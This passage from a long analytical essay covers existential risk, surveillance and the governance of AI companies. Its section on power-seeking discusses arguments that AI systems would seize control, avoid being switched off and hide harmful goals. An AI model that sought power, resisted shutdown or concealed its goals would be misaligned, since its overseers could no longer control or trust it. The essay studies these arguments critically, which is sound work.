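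I do not think this shows that Thorstad is right, because a safe future can dominate the expected-value sum even if it is uncertain.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and that the later risk is one in a million per century. In that scenario, the safe future would be worth about a million centuries and the 10 per cent cut would gain about 16,000*v*. Weighted by its 1 per cent chance, that gain is still 160*v*. Thorstad's low figures therefore hold only for someone who gives such scenarios almost no chance. But this reply makes the case for acting now depend again on a small probability of an enormous benefit, for which there is little evidence.

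Advanced AI might bring lasting safety by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage all the other risks, but Thorstad sets this route aside as too complicated for the paper. It is the most important route for the question of who should hold power. If only a permanent controller can end the time of perils, then the reply to Thorstad and the case for concentrating power need the same assumption, and the calculation should include the dangers posed by the controller itself.

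### Would AI seek power?

The size of *r* depends partly on AI, which Ord and many other longtermists rank as the leading existential risk this century. A central argument for that ranking is that capable AI systems will try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that developers will become able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that agents with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than agents that only look acceptable. On his account, some of the flawed agents will seek power over people, and this will grow until humanity permanently loses control.

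The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad objects that power's usefulness is too weak a premise. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if agents want power enough to accept the permanent defeat of humanity in order to get it.

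AI systems have learned the wrong goal in real cases. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and take a different one as an agent. Thorstad himself notes that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them.

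Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that under most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Being switched off closes every option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now enter Dreamland. Thorstad takes this as evidence that counting reassigned rewards is a poor guide to what a trained agent will do, rather than as a very easy safety measure for engineers. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her could in theory have had those values swapped, but no ordinary upbringing would have made that likely.

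Thorstad then cites the British summit on AI risk in 2023, a Californian bill and more than $600 million given to one campaigning institute, and says that concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument. That is reasonable, but how much proof a measure needs should depend on how burdensome it is and how easily a government can undo it. A duty to report accidents needs much less proof than a worldwide ban on training large models. Thorstad also shows only that the leading arguments fail to establish power-seeking, not that the risk is low, and the paper does not address people who deliberately use AI to cause mass deaths.

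### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave the distant future out of their calculations, and that they would still have reasons to act. Many voters do not think it an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never exist. A government that took the longtermist argument literally would also demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Other critics pressed the democratic objection much further, but Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism and want a policy that voters could accept.

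Shulman and Thornley take their estimates for the next hundred years mainly from Ord: a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk of one from engineered pandemics and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one global catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 per cent a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and the world population should stay below nine billion until 2035. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85 per cent, or about 1 per cent, which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

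Cost-benefit analysis values a reduction in the risk of death by how much people will pay for it. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the catastrophe would kill five in nine Americans. In a country of 340 million people, the programme prevents 340 million × 0.001 × 5/9, or about 189,000 deaths in expectation. At $10 million per death averted, which is in the range that American agencies use, the benefit is about $1.9 trillion, counting only Americans alive today. A government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the programme and the benefits would still far exceed the cost.

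The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a programme would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The AI risk estimate already multiplies two judgments, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and a programme's effect on that risk is even harder to estimate. But the argument does limit what a government should spend. On the same assumptions, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about $19 million to Americans, so a government would have grounds to refuse a programme that did this for $1 billion. Bostrom valued the same reduction at a hundred million lives, which would justify almost any price.

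Much of what Shulman and Thornley recommend against pandemics requires money and staff more than new authority: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and ways to detect engineered germs. They argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Longtermists could then try to persuade voters to pay for extras, such as refuges from which civilisation might recover. If Shulman and Thornley are right, a state can achieve most of the reduction in risk without anyone accepting that the far future overrides the wishes of the living.

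### The urn of inventions

Vaccines and safer laboratories may not be enough if somebody discovers an easy way to destroy a city. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly by luck.

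His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass works just as well. Some people would evade a ban on physics research, and no state could confiscate all the world's glass. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would do it, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

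The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone abhors, no mechanism can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wishing to destroy. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

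| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive force | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to disaster | Much worse global warming | Global governance, usually without close surveillance |
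| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger and destroys by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution, if others do not rush ahead |

The accidental type is less fanciful than its example. Scientists predicted that an American bomb test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom mentions AI in a note as a possible case of type 2a. A company leading a race to build superintelligent machines might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. If that is the problem, watching private citizens would do little to solve it. Bostrom's scheme instead prescribes a way to bind the companies and states in the race.

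He considers milder remedies and finds them incomplete. Stopping all technological progress would itself be close to an existential catastrophe. Researchers could delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but that may only postpone the danger. Making people less destructive helps little against the first type, since a single remaining attacker may be enough. He roughly estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would lower that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

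### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that send encrypted sound and video to computers. When software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

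Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of output after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries but slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. The difference hardly matters to the argument, because he expects savings on ordinary crime to cover the expense, and the serious harm would be to freedom.

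Surveillance within countries would not resolve conflicts between them, and one state that refused to watch its citizens could expose everyone else to a lethal virus. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to compel states. He says that a country that refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it otherwise worked well. Baruch had wanted an international owner for uranium because it was rare and had to be mined. If the danger comes from knowledge and household materials, controls would have to apply to people's behaviour instead.

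The hypothesis is an argument that somebody must act, but it leaves largely open who should have the power to do so. Bostrom notes that a single superpower strong enough to impose safety on the rest of the world in an emergency would satisfy it as well as a treaty organisation would, and that it does not require the means to be fully legitimate.

Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that governments can be slow to respond even to a danger they recognize, while a new threat could emerge within days. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. If a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger explains the next day how to turn it into a weapon, governments will have no time to design a surveillance system. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly idle. Bostrom admits that this would create the means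 for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use the system that way.

He also regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not judge whether more surveillance and global governance would be good overall. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter complains that critics misread him, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biological discovery could kill billions. The commenter is right that he does not simply recommend the Panopticon, but slightly overstates the case. The paper's summary for policymakers says that a general ability to handle easy weapons of mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention arrives.

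### Extinction against tyranny

Bostrom also writes that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" in return for a general ability to stop such threats. Simple arithmetic can clarify how large an increase would be worth accepting.

Suppose a new world authority lowers the probability of extinction by *e* but adds a probability *t* of a permanent tyranny, which would destroy a share *d* of the future's value *V*. The authority gains *e* × *V* and costs *t* × *d* × *V*, so creating it is worthwhile only if

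*t* < *e*/*d*.

If an authority cuts extinction risk by one percentage point and tyranny would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value, the break-even increase in tyranny risk is 1/0.8, or 1.25 percentage points. By this measure, the authority is worth having if it adds one point of tyranny risk but not if it adds two. At break-even, the expected gain and loss are both 10¹⁴ lives if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, and both 10⁸ if only 10¹⁰ are, so here too the break-even point does not depend on the number of future lives.

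The estimate of *d* matters more. If tyranny would destroy half of the future's value, the authority may add up to two points of risk. If a cruel enough regime would be worse than extinction, so that *d* is 150 per cent, the authority may add only about 0.67 points.

The sum comes out very differently for a temporary tyranny. If the authority were certain to become a dictatorship that removed 80 per cent of life's value for a thousand years and then collapsed, in a future lasting a billion years, the loss would be less than a millionth of *V*. One point less extinction risk would gain a hundredth of *V*, over ten thousand times as much. A strong longtermist who relied on this sum alone would accept the dictatorship. For people alive today, who would spend the rest of their lives under it, a thousand-year tyranny is as bad as a permanent one, and if they count only themselves the limit is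 again 1.25 points. India's Emergency, with its millions of sterilisations, would be negligible in a calculation over a billion years, which is a good reason not to decide who gets emergency powers by such a calculation alone.

A disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, the threshold in Bostrom's paper, would be horrifying, but humanity would probably recover from it. By the standard of his earlier papers, a recoverable disaster does far less harm to the long-term future than a permanent tyranny. For a longtermist, a surveillance state that prevented only recoverable disasters would therefore have a very small *e*, which could offset hardly any added *t*.

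The larger difficulty is that *e* and *t* probably rise together. An authority able to stop any individual from secretly building a weapon could also stop anyone from secretly organising an opposition. Bostrom recognises that better social control would help despots survive, and that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. He hopes that engineers could design a system that runs only when several independent parties consent and shows each official only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse system from being built in a panic. Both are possible, but the second depends on careful people still controlling the system when a panic comes.

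No one can estimate either probability to within a quarter of a percentage point, so the formula cannot show that a world authority would be safe. It is more useful for comparing designs. Bostrom suggests starting with measures such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These might lower extinction risk by only a small fraction of a percentage point, but they add almost nothing to the risk of permanent tyranny, and a government can repeal them if they fail.

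## AI companies founded to make AI safe, 2010–2023

By the time Bostrom wrote about reckless rivals in a race to superintelligence, several people had founded AI companies because of much the same worry. They reasoned that somebody would build powerful AI whatever anyone else did and that the outcome would depend on who built it, so careful people should build it first. On this view, the remedy is a well-funded company, and its founders should hold the power.

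In May 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that he thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the internet entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and Altman himself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, which became public through a later court case between Musk and Altman.

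Even if AI is coming anyway and careful builders are better than careless ones, that does not mean these five should direct it. Altman's email also gave no reason to think AI could not be stopped. That claim is partly self-fulfilling, since everyone who founds a laboratory because of it makes AI harder to stop.

### DeepMind's conditions

Altman singled out Google because it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When they sold the company in 2014, they asked for a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

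DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more autonomy from Google. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended. Google still owned the laboratory and could overrule it. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work and Google's use of the technology.

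The ban on military use was tested in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI for classified work while its own researchers protested, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). International Business Times' *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract covers "any lawful government purpose". It rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government use, so it is hard to see how Google would enforce the limits. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking Thorstad criticised, tried to prevent the deal, failed and resigned.

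In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive. The new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google described Hassabis's new job as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, but three DeepMind engineers said in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. DeepMind's founders had secured promises in 2014, but after the sale they had little leverage beyond the option to leave.

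### OpenAI as a counterweight

Altman and Musk announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, whom they had recruited from Google. They proposed to make AI safer by spreading it widely. In a draft reply to a journalist's fact-checker, Brockman argued that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

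Within a month of OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever told his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought they could keep the science private as long as everyone shared the benefits, although openness helped with recruitment for the moment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI's leaders had therefore accepted early on that they might one day hold a powerful technology that others lacked, the position they feared Google would reach.

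OpenAI also had to compete with Google for people and hardware. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay, and each member of the founding team got another $100,000 a year. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what they needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", which OpenAI (2024) published during Musk's lawsuit against the company. He wrote that OpenAI should have the best results in the field every year, expand from 600 specialised processors to 5,000, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion.

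Donations could not pay for what OpenAI needed. Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion in funding at the launch and offered to cover whatever others did not give. He gave $38 million during the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By the summer of 2017, Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a company that could raise money from investors, but they still had to settle who would control it.

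### Musk's terms

Most of the evidence about the dispute comes from emails that OpenAI chose to publish while Musk was suing it. The selection favors OpenAI, but Musk did write the emails attributed to him.

In September 2017 Musk proposed to appoint four directors of the new company, leaving three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Under his plan, the board would grow to perhaps sixteen members, leaving him a quarter of the votes. He added that if all the other directors opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

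The voting rules would have let Musk keep his majority on the board for as long as he liked. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer. Musk also wanted to be chief executive and, according to a message from his associate Shivon Zilis, to own between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares.

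Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over it, and they feared he would keep that control whatever he now intended. They argued that because all of them worried Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

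They were uneasy about Altman too. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it fitted with his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from objecting sooner. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

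This exchange is the clearest case of founders using their argument about rivals against one another. Anyone who fears that others will misuse AGI has a reason both to seek control of it and to deny them control. In January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and suggested expanding either OpenAI itself or the AI work at Tesla. He left the following month. According to an earlier account by OpenAI, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

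Brockman had replied to Musk in January that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. He also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A little over a year later, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.

Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in California took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jury ruled only on deadlines, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026),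 so the case did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk promised to appeal. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) mentioned only that promise for the main case, though it reported that his company xAI had appealed in a separate case about trade secrets.

### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, published after Musk's departure, OpenAI made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. With this clause, OpenAI accepted that if what matters is that careful people build AGI, those people need not be its own.

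Under its charter, OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI to deserve its help, and no outsider could force it to act. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A company founded out of distrust of the leading laboratory is unlikely to conclude that the laboratory deserves its help.

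OpenAI has also not announced that any rival has met the charter's condition, although Hassabis told colleagues in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand". The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman (2026) did not repeat its promise in *Our principles*. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) pointed out the omission. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is looser because it does not require OpenAI to give up the lead.

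### Anthropic and its trust

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had lost confidence in OpenAI's direction. They made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that legal form alone does not stop investors from choosing directors who care mostly about profit. In 2023 the company therefore gave a special class of shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees could appoint and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. On paper, they could overrule the investors by changing the board, and the board could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

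However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not say how large. This protected the company against foolish trustees, but it also let investors overrule the body meant to restrain them if enough of them agreed. The trustees appointed their first director only in May 2024, after OpenAI's board had shown how hard it can be to use such a power.

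### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the for-profit company. Most directors held no shares in the company, investors had no vote in choosing them, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. Altman told an interviewer in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three outside OpenAI directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them and removed Brockman as chair. Sutskever had compiled a dossier of roughly 70 pages beforehand, according to gentic.news's summary of a report in The New Yorker. The directors told the public almost none of this. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including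 Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

Employees had various reasons to sign. Many trusted Altman more than a board that would not explain its decision, and his dismissal had endangered a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Toner reportedly told executives that even the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of a charter that put humanity first, but the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft and continued the work there, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

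In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's view that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They wrote that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In 2023, the staff's ability to leave together decided who ran OpenAI.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode was therefore not a clean test of whether a board could stop a dangerous AI system. But a board that wanted to halt a profitable model for safety reasons would face the same employees and investor, and would need a plan for keeping them.

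OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation formally keeps control because it appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But at the time of the change, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so replacing that board would have required most of them to remove themselves. The eighth, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI promised that one of the other seven would do the same within a year.

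Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 form dropped the last reference to safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording serves the same goal, and it still discusses safety elsewhere.

### Does another careful company lower the risk?

Even if every one of these structures had worked, the argument for founding a company would still depend on its lowering the total risk compared with a world in which it did not exist. Let *b* be the risk of catastrophe if other companies build powerful AI, and *a* the lower risk if the new company does. Let *s* be the chance that the new company gets there first. Let *h* be the change in everyone's risk that its presence causes, positive if it makes the others hurry and negative if they copy its precautions. The total risk with the company is

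*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* + *h*,

which is lower than *b* only if *h* < *s* × (*b* − *a*).

Suppose that *b* is 20 per cent, *a* is 10 per cent and the company has a one in four chance of being first. Its caution lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, to 17.5 per cent. If its arrival also shortens the time for safety work and adds 3 points to everyone's risk (*h* = 3), the total rises to 20.5 per cent. If instead the other companies copy its methods and everyone's risk falls by 2 points (*h* = −2), the total is 15.5 per cent.

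Altman's 2015 email relied mainly on the company being first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies much more on a negative *h*. In the strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a precaution is possible, publishes its methods, and attracts staff and customers who care about the precaution. Competitors then copy it to keep up. Amodei denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so.

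Some outside evidence suggests that other AI companies imitated Anthropic. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The British government had also asked companies for such policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

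Amodei admits that the strategy contains "a real tension". A leading company is better able to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall, though as chief executive he is judging his own company. He also now wants laws to control the pace of development, which suggests that he doesn't expect Anthropic's example alone to be enough.

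Critics object that each of these companies has sped up the race it was meant to make safer. OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. Every new company competed for the same researchers and chips and gave investors another reason to spend. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had the most visible effect. Google, which had largely kept its own chatbots from the public, hurried to release one and merged its two main AI laboratories the following spring.

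A defender can reply that Google already had the researchers, the chips and the money, and that its scientists had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Powerful AI would probably have arrived without OpenAI, perhaps some years later. Anthropic's early restraint fits this reply. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, but this did not slow the field, and ChatGPT set off the rush a few months later. This weakens the claim that a careful entrant makes everyone safer, at least where the precaution is to wait.

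Nobody has measured *h*, and founders are poorly placed to estimate *b* − *a*, the difference between their own trustworthiness and that of their competitors. New Humanist describes a pattern of AI leaders trusting their own future superintelligence and fearing everyone else's. Musk warned in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and now says xAI can be trusted to build superintelligence. Sutskever and Brockman, who knew both Musk and Altman well and shared their fear of Google, were unwilling in 2017 to rely on either man's good intentions.

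## Critics of longtermism on democracy, money and status, 2021–2024

Sutskever and Brockman worried about which founder would end up controlling AI. From 2021, several critics had a similar concern about the scholars and donors behind the idea of existential risk. A small number of unelected researchers, most of them in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, were advising governments on which dangers mattered most. The critics disputed the moral case for putting the prevention of extinction first and the standing of the people who made that case, but mostly left open whether AI is dangerous.

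### A definition that rules out stopping

The first of these critiques, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology has value, and total utilitarianism is the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. They acknowledge that not every publication drawing on this approach supports all of it, but say the most widely read ones adopt much of it.

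Their main argument concerns Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be a catastrophe. So would a permanent decision to stop developing dangerous technology, even if it removed the largest source of extinction risk. Someone who accepts the definition can only choose between building the technology carefully and building it while keeping everyone under close surveillance.

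Cremer and Kemp see the effects in the field's advice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the century but recommended research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, repeated this advice in a report for British policymakers. Writers in the field often say that nobody can halt a technology, yet they are more willing to restrict dangerous experiments in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the field treats AI more gently because its imagined utopia depends on AI. They also point out that governments have given up technologies before, as with the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war. Weather modification was easy to give up, since nobody had shown that it could win a war.

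The best reply is that Bostrom's definition rules out only a permanent stop. He calculated in 2003 that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a pause of a few decades would lose very little by comparison. The definition therefore cannot explain why Ord preferred research to delay. A belief that delay is infeasible explains it better, and people can test that belief without agreeing on what a good future is.

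Cremer and Kemp also say that the definition treats stagnation and extinction as morally equivalent. Putting two outcomes in the same category does not make them equally bad, but how close they are depends on how many lives the future could hold. If it could hold 10⁵² simulated lives, a society that stays on Earth and produces only 10¹⁶ loses almost all of them, so stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction. If 10¹⁶ is the most possible, that society loses none. Cremer and Kemp's point is that the choice between these figures depends on what someone thinks a good future would contain.

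Ord's own definition avoids technological maturity and refers to the destruction of "humanity's long-term potential". Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it is. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, including extinction. So they propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are desirable. Separating the two would also help the public understand the field's estimates. Newspapers have often reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers futures in which people survive.

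Distinguishing between preventing extinction and protecting humanity's potential is useful when someone asks for power. People who agree on little else can support giving a government authority to prevent extinction, but a government that seeks authority to protect humanity's potential also has to decide which societies are worth having.

### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has neglected the new dangers that every response to a danger brings. Their main historical example is American nuclear policy. Because the United States feared a sudden attack, it gave the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons, and it built up military secrecy that weakened democratic control without clearly making anyone safer. They also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, which argued that if a state went ahead with a technology able to destroy the biosphere, outside any treaty, other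 states should treat the decision as aggression and could infringe its sovereignty preemptively. Russell's ultimatum to Moscow rested on similar reasoning. They are less fair to Bostrom's 2019 paper. They call mass surveillance his "preferred solution", but he declined to say whether it would be good overall.

Their remedy is to let ordinary citizens help choose which risks to take. They adopt the political theorist Hélène Landemore's account of democracy, in which a diverse group of people with equal power deliberate and then vote or otherwise combine their preferences. Researchers would survey what people want from the far future and recruit colleagues from more varied backgrounds. Deliberative assemblies would consider policy recommendations, which would then need approval from a wider group of citizens.

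One reason these critics give for favouring democracy is that diverse groups make better judgments. They rely partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the model's assumptions almost guarantee its result, so it is weak support for a claim about real assemblies. Another reason is that voters restrain extreme measures because they would bear the consequences. There is better evidence for this, since democracies rarely suffer famines and Indian voters removed the government that had sterilised millions.

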